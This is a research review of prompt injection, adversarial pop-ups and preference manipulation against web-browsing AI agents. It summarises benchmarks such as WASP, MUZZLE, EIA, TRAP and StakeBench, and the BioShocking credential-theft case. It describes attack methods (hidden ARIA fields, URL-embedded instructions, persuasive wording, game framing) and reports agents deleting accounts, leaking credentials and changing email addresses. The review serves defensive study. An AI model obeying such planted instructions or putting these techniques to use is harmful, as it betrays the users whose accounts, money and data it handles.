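# Prompt injection, adversarial pop-ups and preference manipulation against web-browsing AI agents

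## How a web agent reads a page and who can write on it

A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a task for a user. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) sorts these agents by where the browser runs: add-ons to the user's own browser, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome; programs that drive a browser directly, such as BrowserUse; and services that browse from a company's servers, in which it includes OpenAI's Operator. In all three kinds, a language model takes in text and images from the open web and uses them in deciding what to do next.

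Strangers write much of that text. Some of them can plant instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, or more precisely indirect prompt injection, because a third party places the content. Others don't change the agent's task but influence a choice within it, such as which product to buy. Both attacks depend on how a page reaches the model and who contributed to its content.

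### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a Bluetooth speaker in the shopping cart, and the shop has eight speakers that fit the request. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on requests of this kind, with eight items per page, in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*.

The agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a representation of the current page, called the observation. It outputs an action, such as typing "Bluetooth speaker" into the search box. Other software performs the action in a browser, and the page the site returns supplies the next observation. The loop runs until the model stops and gives an answer. *VisualWebArena*, a test suite by Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), gives an agent twelve possible actions: click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, open a tab, close a tab, switch tabs, go to an address, go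 back, go forward, or stop. Commercial tools offer more. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for the company's current browsing interface, lists 27 functions that are on by default. The model may chain several in one turn, such as clicking the search box, typing and pressing Enter, so it can act two or three times on a single observation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, write one step of the loop as

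$$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, [H_t])$$

Here $f$ is the model and $t$ is the step number. At step $t$, the model receives the observation $o_t$ and outputs the action $a_t$. The user's request is $p_u$, and the system prompt $p_s$ contains the developer's standing instructions. The history $H_t$ lists the agent's previous actions, $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$, and is in brackets because some agents don't use it. When the agent reaches the results page, $o_t$ contains the eight listings and $a_t$ might be a click on one of them.

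An attacker who can only write on web pages cannot directly change $f$, $p_u$ or $p_s$, but can change the page so that the model receives an altered observation $o_t'$ and returns a different action, $a_t'$. One altered observation may cause a series of wrong steps, since the wrong click leads to a new page and is added to the history. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to its user's Reddit profile and replaces the email address with the attacker's. The attacker then receives the verification codes and controls the account.

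### What reaches the model

Every web agent receives only part of a page, as Koh and colleagues describe it, and the part the model gets varies from one agent to the next.

A screenshot shows the page as a browser draws it, including layout, colour, photographs and any words inside images. It leaves out everything in the page's code that the browser does not draw. To use screenshots, an agent needs a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots for its main results, on the grounds that every application has a screen while many lack clean structural data.

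Screenshots make it hard for a model to point to an element, because it has to give the target's pixel coordinates. Set-of-Mark avoids this by having software draw a numbered box around every clickable element before taking the screenshot, so the model can answer with a number. The boxes also show the model which elements are clickable, which it would otherwise have to guess.

The accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and fields, which browsers produce for screen readers. *WebArena* (2023), the mostly text-based forerunner of VisualWebArena, describes it as a subset of the page's code that is more compact but keeps most of the structure. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark, shows one wiki home page in several forms, and the tree omits the metadata at the top of the HTML. Each entry is short. A link, for example, appears as the word "link", its label,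 and a reference that the agent can use to click it. Anthropic's documentation recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot, since it often costs less and its references still work when the layout shifts. The tree doesn't work for graphics that a script draws directly, for embedded video, or often for frames that load from another site, so the agent uses screenshots for these.

The tree can also contain content that sighted visitors don't see, such as ARIA tags, the labels that site developers write for screen readers. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page explains that its Atlas browser relies on these tags to interpret a page's structure. Whoever writes them can therefore address the agent and blind visitors without sighted visitors noticing. In research on phone agents, *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) notes that interface trees include hidden and off-screen elements,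 and *Not an A11y* (2026) treats the whole tree as an untrusted channel for that reason. How much hidden content reaches the agent depends on the tool. By default, Anthropic's specification for reading a page includes only visible elements, but the model can request more.

Raw HTML is the page's source code. It contains nearly everything, including comments, scripts, metadata, hidden elements, and much of the styling that hides them. It is long and doesn't show what the page looks like. Some agents also get a one-sentence caption for each image, written by a separate model. Captions let a text-only model shop by appearance to a limited extent. But an attacker who fools the captioning model also fools the agent, because the agent sees only the caption.

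The format in which a model receives a page appears to affect how often it obeys planted text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 different injections from the live web and had 13 models summarise the pages that carried them, in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they got plain text with all markup removed, in 1.1% when they got HTML or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and in 0.2% when they got the full server response. This is probably because markup shows that an instruction was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like an ordinary sentence. The gap overstates the protection, because long inputs exceeded some models' capacity and a run that fails is not evidence of resistance. Error rates rose to 20.3% on HTML and 25.8% on full responses. Summarising is also a milder test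 than acting, so these figures are better evidence about formats than about the danger to a working agent.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software tries to keep commands and data separate, but a language model receives both in a single input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes this input as a continuous stream of tokens (words and word fragments) that includes the system prompt, the user's request, earlier turns, web pages and the model's own reasoning. Tags mark whose text is whose, and web pages come under a "tool" tag that should carry little authority. But the model can fail to identify these roles correctly or fail to act on them. It may mistake text on a page for the user's words, and the paper finds that this confusion predicts which injections succeed.

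Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that training models to rank instructions above data, or marking which text is data, imposes a distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency prefers to see the model as a confusable deputy, a program with real authority that an outsider can manipulate into using that authority on the outsider's behalf.

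Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that anyone could attack a model remotely by placing prompts in material it was likely to retrieve, and they named this indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper compares a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs arbitrary code. Its taxonomy of harms includes data theft, fraud, malware, manipulated summaries and denial of service. They also showed that web page text hidden from the human reader could steer the GPT-4-powered Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar.

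That assistant mainly chatted with users, whereas a web agent can spend their money. Developers have spent the years since then training models to resist prompt injection, but the problem remains. Anthropic's documentation, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, still warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's.

### Who can write on the page

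Liu and colleagues divide attackers into site owners and malicious users who can only post content. They count intruders who have gained an owner's control as site owners. For a shop, it helps to divide attackers further.

| Position | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner or intruder | Everything on the site: code, hidden elements, pop-ups, pixels, the order of listings | The user's request, the agent's software |
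| Advertiser | The picture, words and link inside a paid slot | The page around the slot |
| Commenter | The text of a review, post, profile or message; a star rating | Layout, code, other people's text |
| Seller | The title, description and photos of its own listing | Rival listings, layout, code |

A site owner's powers extend only to the owner's own site, so someone who builds a malicious site still has to get agents to visit it. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) assumes that the attacker's page already ranks among the search results the model receives, and notes that getting it there takes ordinary search optimisation. Advertisers skip that step by paying to appear on a site that agents already visit. Many ads load in a frame from another domain, so an agent may see them mainly in its screenshots.

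Commenters and sellers can do the least to a page, but they get access most easily because shops invite them to post. Syros and colleagues let their attacker use comments, form fields, profile pages and messages, and optionally host a site, but not access a site's server code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, set stricter limits and let an attacker on the page of their simulated shop control only reviews, their ratings and seller-provided product data. They argue that a test which lets the attacker insert arbitrary code measures a threat that no real reviewer or seller poses. That's a fair point, and it means readers can learn little about what a rival seller could do from the success rate of an attacker with a site owner's powers.

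Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 prompt injections. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, third parties such as people posting job ads 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. Many of the injections were defensive, aimed at scrapers that copy content or bots that fill in forms, so these figures don't make site owners the main danger to shoppers. The search also relied on a list of 3,963 known phrases of the "ignore previous instructions" type, so it would have missed a listing that only praises the speaker it sells.

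Attackers differ in knowledge as well as position. In Liu and colleagues' definition, a white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters, the system prompt and the types of observation the agent uses. With the parameters, an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would shift the output. A black-box attacker has none of this information and doesn't know the user's request. Others use "black-box" more loosely. Jiang and colleagues apply it to a seller who cannot look inside the model but can observe users' requests and watch how the agent responds to trial edits. Knowing the requests is a realistic assumption for someone selling speakers, because they are easy to guess. Even without access to a closed model's internals, an attacker can download an open model, tune an attack on it with full access, and then try the result on the closed one.

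### Takeover and preference manipulation

An attack on an agent viewing the eight speakers can end in two ways. In a takeover attack, text planted in a review sends the agent to the account settings, where it replaces the user's email address with the attacker's. In preference manipulation, the agent puts a suitable Bluetooth speaker in the cart, as asked, but it picks one seller's speaker more often than it otherwise would because that seller reworked the listing.

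A "takeover attack", as used here, is anything that makes the agent perform an action outside the user's task. Preference manipulation, or a selection-bias attack, means changing an item's content so that an agent doing its assigned task picks that item more often. The name "preference manipulation" comes from Nestaas and colleagues, who observed that such an attack only has to make the model rate one product as better, while the model still follows its user's instructions.

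The two families can share tools. In some of their attacks, Nestaas and colleagues used hidden text that explicitly told the model to recommend a particular camera. This is a prompt injection, but it also counts as preference manipulation because the agent's task was to recommend a camera. An agent can also be taken over and still finish its task. Wang and colleagues use the term "stealthy parasitism" for attacks that succeed while the user's task still completes. For example, the agent might leak a home address while buying the speaker the user wanted. The families differ in whether the attacker gains from an extra action or from the choice that the user delegated.

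If an agent sent to buy a speaker changes an email address, that single action is a strong sign that something went wrong. Choosing a particular speaker once is much weaker evidence, because an agent will pick any suitable speaker some of the time. Preference manipulation is therefore measured by the selection rate, the share of trials in which the agent picks the target item, compared with the rate expected by chance. With eight listings, the chance rate is 1 in 8, or 12.5%.

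The 12.5% holds even for an agent with strong preferences, provided the experimenter draws the target at random and the agent always picks exactly one item. If $p_i$ is the probability that the agent picks listing $i$, the expected selection rate of a random target is $\frac{1}{8}(p_1 + \dots + p_8)$, and the eight probabilities sum to one. The unattacked rate for a particular listing can be far from 12.5% because shopping agents have strong preferences. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. If an agent picks a speaker 30% of the time, the cause may be a doctored description or just a good spot on the page. To tell which, the experimenter has to compare that rate with the rate for the same listing, in the same spot, before the edit.

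## Instructions planted in page text and code

A takeover attack can start from an ordinary forum post. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) reports one on a copy of Reddit, where a user had asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to upvote a post. The attacker had written on the page that the upvote function had moved, and had added a link. The agent's observation contained both the real upvote button and the attacker's text, and the agent clicked the link.

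The link opened the user's own account settings. The attacker had put a second instruction in a part of the link's URL that websites ignore, so the page loaded normally. But the agent's software passed the current URL to the model at every step, including the instruction. The model treated changing the account's email address as its objective, typed in the attacker's email address, saved the form and stopped without upvoting anything.

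The user's request stayed in the model's input throughout, but the attacker presented each detour as a step the agent had to complete before it could upvote. Following the attacker's instructions therefore looked like a way to carry out the user's request. Many later attacks use the same technique.

### What a person can see

The attacker's post was visible to anyone reading that page. Such text reaches an agent whatever format it receives the page in, but a moderator or the user may notice it. Pop-ups can also carry visible instructions.

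Hidden text avoids that risk, but planting it usually requires a site owner's access, and an agent that uses only screenshots never sees it. An attacker can also add a false form field. The user wants the agent to fill in a form, so the attack works if the agent types in the wrong field. The agent doesn't have to leave its task or obey anything that looks like a command.

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses false form fields to attack SeeAct, an agent framework that picks each action in two stages. In the first, the model gets only a screenshot and describes the next action, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In the second, it also gets the page's HTML and picks the element that fits the description. The most effective version of the attack adds an invisible copy of the genuine field, with an ARIA label stating that this is the right place for the name. The screenshot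 looks normal, so the first stage works as it should. In the second stage, the model finds two fields that fit, but only the false one has a label saying it is the right one. If the agent types there, a script sends the text to the attacker once the typing pauses, then removes the field so that the agent can continue the order normally.

The researchers tested the attack on 177 steps involving personal data, drawn from tasks on real websites, with SeeAct running on GPT-4V (a 2023 model) and two open models. The attack captured the data in up to 70% of steps. The invisible version never captured the user's entire request, because SeeAct decides what to type from the screenshot alone, and an instruction that doesn't appear there can't affect the decision. Making the text faintly visible raised the success rate for capturing the entire request with GPT-4V from 0 to 16%.

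Evtimov and colleagues object that an attacker who controls the fields on a shop's checkout page doesn't need to hijack an agent, because every visitor already types a card number into them. Liao and colleagues assume the attack comes from a rogue developer or a contaminated code library, and either could read the real field as easily as a fake one. The objection therefore mostly holds for names and card numbers, but it is weaker for the full request, which may include travel plans and other details that the user told the agent but would never have entered on that site. This makes the 16% figure for full requests the better measure of the risk that agents add.

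Liao and colleagues wrote their instructions by hand, whereas Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *AdvAgent*, trained a model to write them. They treat each of the agent's actions as a triple $(o, r, e)$: an operation $o$, its argument $r$, and the page element $e$ it acts on. An agent buying shares might type (the operation) "Microsoft" (the argument) into the stock box (the element). The attack changes only the argument:

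$$(o, r, e) \rightarrow (o, r_{adv}, e)$$

The agent then types "NVIDIA" into the same box. Since the user named the stock, this is a takeover, not preference manipulation. The planted text goes into HTML attributes that the browser doesn't draw, and the altered page $h_{adv}$ must look the same as the original page $h$, so $I(h_{adv}) = I(h)$, where $I$ is the rendered image.

To train the writer, Xu and colleagues had a language model draft many candidate texts, ran each against the agent, and sorted them into successes and failures. They fine-tuned the writer on the successes, then trained it on both sets with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred text in a pair relative to the other. The attacker needs to see the agent's responses but not its parameters. The finished text contains a placeholder for the target, so the attacker can switch from NVIDIA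 to Apple without further training.

Against SeeAct with GPT-4V, the attack succeeded on 97.5% of 440 tasks in four domains. The success rate stayed above 88.8% when the agent's prompt included defences, and was 97.0% when the planted text moved to a different HTML field. As Syros and colleagues point out, Xu and colleagues used frozen copies of pages, so the 97.5% counts single wrong actions on a page that couldn't respond, and the attack didn't have to complete a purchase. The attacker also needs control of the trading site's code, and someone with that control could tamper with orders directly.

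### Diverting an agent and completing an attack

WASP responded to both problems. Evtimov and colleagues allowed the attacker to do only what a commenter could, on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. This setup is realistic. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 43 attacks that used hidden text directed at AI on GitHub, GitLab's larger rival.

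The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on Reddit. They include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner, changing an email address and sending a phishing message. The user's tasks are deliberately easy, such as leaving a comment. Evtimov and colleagues paired each goal with two user tasks and two ways of writing the injection, as plain text or through a link like the one in the upvote attack. That makes 84 attempts for each version of the agent.

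They scored every attempt in two ways. A GPT-4o judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attacker had diverted the agent from the user's goal. A program checked the final state of the site to determine whether the attack was complete, for instance whether the project was gone. The table gives results for models from 2024 and early 2025, as counts out of 84.

| Model and page format | Diverted | Attack completed | User's task done |
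|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, accessibility tree | 29 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 27 | 1 | 69 |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree, warned in the system prompt | 14 | 0 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree and Set-of-Mark | 36 | 3 | 58 |
| o1, accessibility tree | 72 | 14 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, screenshots | 49 | 5 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 45 | 3 | 51 |

Across all versions tested, attackers diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of attempts and completed the attack in 0 to 17%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the highest rate of both. It also finished the user's task 59 times. This means that in at least 47 attempts it followed the planted text and still did what the user wanted, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the diversion.

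Evtimov and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand. In nearly half the attempts, its first action after reading the injection advanced the attacker's goal. After that, it sometimes returned to the user's task, and often it clicked on irrelevant elements even while the attacker's goal appeared in its reasoning. Most of the attacker's goals require several correct steps in a row, which these agents were bad at even without an attack. On ordinary tasks from the same two sites, o1 succeeded 21% of the time, GPT-4o 14% to 19%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2%.

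The page format also mattered. Link attacks diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81% of attempts, compared with 26% for plain text, but Claude completed none of the link attacks and 7% of the plain-text ones. Claude worked from screenshots, and a browser's address bar may not show a long address in full, so Claude could click the link and never see the next instruction.

The number of diversions can fall sharply with little change in completed attacks, so counting only diversions can overstate an improvement in security. When Evtimov and colleagues put o1's general instructions in a "developer" message instead of a "system" message, diversions fell from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13.

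All these figures are for attackers who know the user's task and can mention it. Generic wording lowered the diversion rate from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o, both of which had a warning in the system prompt.

### Whether more capable agents close the gap

Evtimov and colleagues call the situation "security by incompetence" and expect it to get worse as agents improve. Their reasoning is easier to check if the rate of completed attacks is split in two:

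$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{diverted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{diverted})$$

The last term, which can be called follow-through, is how often an agent finishes the attacker's task once it has been diverted. For o1 it was 14 out of 72, or 19%, close to the 21% it managed on ordinary tasks. The tasks differ, so the match is rough, but it's what one would expect if a diverted o1 worked about as competently for the attacker as for its user. If so, a model that could finish 80% of ordinary tasks would also finish most of the attacks it started.

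MUZZLE, the system that Syros and colleagues published in February 2026, provides a partial test. They ran attacks with three goals (deleting the user's account, posting a scam link and stealing login details) against an agent on a forum called Postmill, with 15 runs per model. GPT-4o was diverted in 12 runs and completed the attack in seven of them. GPT-4.1, a newer model, was diverted in ten and completed the attack in all ten. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B completed all nine attacks it began.

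Incompetence only partly explains GPT-4o's failure to complete attacks. Syros and colleagues found that it often returned to the user's task partway through, most noticeably when the next action was irreversible. In the account-deletion test, it began following the attacker's instructions in all five runs but deleted the account in only one, while GPT-4.1 began in four and finished all four. Whether a model completes an attack therefore depends on its judgement as well as its skill, and developers could in principle train models to be better at both.

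The software around the model also affects how often an agent completes an attack it has begun. On Gitea, a code-hosting site, GPT-4o completed three of the 11 attacks it began in BrowserUse, where one model plans and acts in a single loop. It completed seven of the nine it began in Agent-E, which has separate planning and browsing models. Agent-E's planner is told only whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the browsing model has started following an attacker's instructions.

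WASP's low completion rates may also reflect the length of its attacks. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that the user tasks take one or two steps while some of the attacker's goals take many, so an agent may seem to resist an attack that is simply too long for it to finish. Its version of the test therefore adds a goal that only requires opening the attacker's address. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a way to restrict what browser agents can do, removes the agent's ability as a factor by replacing the agent with scripts that carry out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks without error. It assumes that a defence should hold even against a fully competent hijacked agent.

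### Attackers who adapt

WASP's attacks were also quite crude, using fixed templates in places chosen by hand. MUZZLE automates both the wording and the placement. It first runs the agent on the user's harmless task and records which parts of each page the agent uses. It ranks these by how likely the agent is to read text there and how easily an outsider can write there. Then it puts a placeholder in the best spot and runs the agent again to see where the text lands in the model's input. A language model rewrites the malicious instruction until the agent's model responds to it, and MUZZLE then tests the whole attack from start to finish. If the attack fails, MUZZLE rewords the instruction if the agent read it and ignored it, or moves it if the agent never saw it.

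MUZZLE completed 44 attacks in 100 runs across four web applications, three models and the two agent frameworks. One run can include several failed tries, so the result applies to an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the agent first. Syros and colleagues then compared MUZZLE's attacks with WASP's template on three applications, ten times each. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time and WASP's 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE because it used goals for which MUZZLE already had a working attack, but the size of the gap still suggests that fixed templates badly understate what a patient attacker can do.

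MUZZLE found that replies to existing posts worked better than new posts, because a new post sank down the busy forum before the agent could see it. GPT-4o did not readily leak login details when told to outright, so MUZZLE sent the agent to a fake login page presented as a verification step for the user's task. GPT-4o entered the username and password in four out of five runs. In two out of five runs of another test, a reply on a classified-ads site sent the agent to a separate database application unrelated to the user's task, where it logged in with stored credentials and deleted a table of orders.

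### Attacks that stay close to the task

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested newer models, but only on shopping tasks. Their benchmark, StakeBench, pairs GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both from 2025) with two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse. They ran each of its 156 indirect injection cases three times per pairing. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action, so the success rates are more comparable to WASP's rates for completed attacks than to its rates for diversions. In NanoBrowser, attacks succeeded 42% of the time against GPT-5 and 69% against Gemini. In BrowserUse, the rate was 53% or 54% for both models. A GPT-5 judge scored the runs and agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of them.

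These rates are far above WASP's 17%, and better models are probably one reason. Another is that many of the attackers' goals are similar to what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping the user's shopping task the same and varying the planted instructions.

| What the planted text asks for | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A different product of the same type | 71% | 79% |
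| A product from another category | 31% | 28% |
| Something other than a purchase | 6% | 28% |

In the same-type cases, the agent departed from the user's task in only about one run in ten. After a successful attack of this kind, the user still gets a plausible product and has no obvious reason to complain.

Wang and colleagues also started BrowserUse at different points in the same task. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began at the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it began at the planted text. From the runs they inspected, the difference seems to come from agents that failed before reaching the injection. They conclude that their rates are a lower bound for more capable agents, which would reach the planted text more often. This is a second way in which agents' incompetence protects users. WASP largely leaves it out because its agents start on the page with the injection.

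Agents sometimes caught inconsistencies. One attack used a hostile review to try to get the agent to cancel an order. When the review's star rating contradicted its text, the success rate fell from 56% to 19% against GPT-5 but stayed at 86% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the reviewer also sets the rating and can easily make it match the text.

### Persuasive wording

If agents are getting better at finishing what they start, it matters a lot how easily an attacker can divert them. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured only this first step in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, counting an attack as successful when the agent clicks the attacker's button or link. They argue that longer tests can't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that fails, and that once an agent is on the attacker's site, the attacker controls everything it reads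 next. However, a click does no harm by itself, and their test doesn't measure what the agent would have done afterwards.

The study used copies of six well-known sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and placed injected instructions where ordinary users can write. Each injection combined one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques known to work on language models. With 18 user tasks, this gave 630 combinations per model.

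| Model (all 2025) | Ordinary tasks completed | Clicked the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

The average was 25%. The two most capable models were among the hardest to divert, so more capable models aren't necessarily more susceptible. Llama's low rate is less reassuring, because the model failed at most things it tried. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent encountered the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing, which inconveniences the user even if the attacker gets no click.

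The choice of psychological principle made a moderate difference. Appeals to what other people had done ("social proof") worked in 32% of the runs that used them, and appeals to shared identity in 18%. Among the techniques, commands to ignore earlier instructions worked least often, at 15%, about half the rate of the most effective technique. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for these commands, so the injections that are easiest to find may also be the least effective.

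The way an attack was presented mattered more than its psychological appeal. In a controlled comparison on the copy of Gmail, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked a button in 46% of trials and a text link in 6%, and the two other models tested showed similar gaps. Placement had an even larger effect. Three open models had to check a LinkedIn-style profile to see whether a candidate could work in the EU. An attack in the profile's "About" section, where the answer would normally be, succeeded more than half the time, while the same attack in a random post on the main feed succeeded in 4% of trials or fewer.

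Small changes that tied the wording to the user's task also made attacks more successful. On the calendar site, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text, for example by mentioning the details of a meeting instead of "content", and the average attack success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about attacks that resemble the task. But successful attacks on GPT-5 rose only from one in 35 to two in 35.

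GPT-5's injection rate was 13% in TRAP but 42% to 53% in StakeBench, which used different sites, agent software and attacks. TRAP's attacks led to an unrelated pornographic site, while StakeBench's often led to another product in the same shop. A model's injection rate therefore means little without a description of the attack, and this includes the rates that developers publish for current models.

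Attacks also carry over from one model to another. Those that worked on GPT-5 worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

### BioShocking: theft as a game

In June 2026, LayerX, which sells browser security products, announced an attack that had worked on six commercial tools, even though commercial products often have safeguards that research agents lack. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* lists them as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and three smaller products (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma).

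The attacker disguises the page as a game with its own rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reports that the agent first solved a rigged puzzle, then followed the page's instructions to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That second page redirected to the user's work GitHub repository, where the user was already logged in, and the agent copied out login credentials as if this were the next move in the game. None of the six tools flagged this as a breach of their rules. According to LayerX, quoted by SecurityWeek, an agent convinced it is playing a game will apply "game logic" to whatever it does. MUZZLE's fake verification page worked similarly, giving the agent an innocent reason for a harmful act.

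The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had set up for the test. LayerX has a commercial interest in making AI browsers look unsafe. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack can work on all six products, but it doesn't establish how often it would work on ordinary users, who would first have to send their agents to the attacker's page.

LayerX reported the problem to all six vendors, and OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. PointGuard AI, another security company, wrote in *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* that Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and the three smaller vendors didn't respond. On 30 June, Android Authority reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) that most vendors still hadn't fixed the problem.

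## Adversarial pop-ups

An attacker can also plant text in a pop-up, a clickable box that covers part of the page. Site owners and advertisers can both place pop-ups. Most people have learned to close or ignore them. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested whether agents do the same.

The researchers made no effort to disguise their pop-ups, which would look suspicious to most people. They argue that when an agent works with little or no supervision, it doesn't matter whether a person would have noticed the attack.

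### The parts of a pop-up

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the username in a Chrome profile to Thomas. The pop-up for this task starts with an attention hook, a short phrase in capitals that a language model writes by summarising the user's request. An instruction to click the pop-up appears below the hook. It identifies the pop-up by its screen coordinates or, for some agents that use Set-of-Mark, by the number on its box. An information banner with the word "OK" makes the pop-up look like a button.

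The last part is the alternative text, the description that web pages attach to images for people who can't see them. It repeats the hook and the instruction, so both also reach agents that read the accessibility tree.

This standard version assumes that the attacker knows the user's request, the pop-up's exact position and the software the agent runs on. Few real attackers would know all that. The researchers used it to measure the worst case, then removed the assumptions one at a time.

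### How often agents clicked

The experiments covered five models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attempted 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a test suite for agents that operate a desktop computer, and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena. On OSWorld, each model did the tasks once with plain screenshots and once with Set-of-Mark screenshots and the accessibility tree. On VisualWebArena, they all used Set-of-Mark.

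The researchers' software inserted a pop-up into the agent's observation at every step where the screen had room. Clicking it only used up a step, and agents had 15 steps per task on OSWorld and 30 on VisualWebArena. The attack success rate is the share of steps with a pop-up on which the agent clicked it. It averaged 93% on OSWorld with plain screenshots, 92% on OSWorld with Set-of-Mark and 73% on VisualWebArena, for an overall average of 86%. Rates ranged from 62% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena to 100% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from plain screenshots.

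Pop-ups also cut average task success across all models and settings by 47% in relative terms, from 34.7% to 18.5%. The loss was largest on OSWorld with Set-of-Mark, where success fell from 35.6% to 6.4%. On VisualWebArena, it fell only from 53.3% to 45.8%. More than half of VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, so an agent allowed 30 steps could waste many of its steps and still finish.

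Task success is a poor measure of how dangerous a pop-up is, because these agents could carry on after clicking, whereas in a real attack the first click could start a download or open the attacker's site. Pop-ups can also lower task success when agents don't click them. GPT-4o completed 63.9% of the VisualWebArena tasks without pop-ups, 52.8% with blank pop-ups that it never clicked, and 45.8% under the full attack, so the blank pop-ups alone accounted for more than half of the drop. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from harmless pop-ups like those from chat programs, which cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model built to operate computers, from 24.2% to 10.3% on OSWorld tasks.

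### What made the pop-ups work

Zhang, Yu and Yang then changed the pop-up or the agent's instructions, testing GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table gives the percentage of steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up.

| Version | OSWorld, plain screenshots | OSWorld, Set-of-Mark | VisualWebArena, Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| No text | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
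| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Hook guessed from the screen | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Fake virus alert as the hook | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction to click, without a position | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Empty alternative text | – | 68.1 | 42.9 |
| Agent told to ignore pop-ups | 95.9 | 93.4 | 60.3 |
| Agent also told to ignore instructions to click | 52.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

Blank pop-ups drew clicks on at most 3.7% of steps, so agents were responding to the words and not to the box itself.

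The hook worked best when the attacker knew the user's request. When a language model had to guess the request from the screen, the average success rate fell by 61%, and on VisualWebArena the agent clicked the pop-up in only 8.0% of steps. Guessing may be harder on the web because a user could want many things from the front page of a shop or forum.

A fake virus alert, though unrelated to the user's request, worked almost as well as the standard hook against the agent that used plain screenshots. That agent tended to deal with the supposed virus before starting its task. The alert worked much less well against Set-of-Mark agents, which also received the alert as alternative text. The researchers suspect that the written alert triggered the models' safety training.

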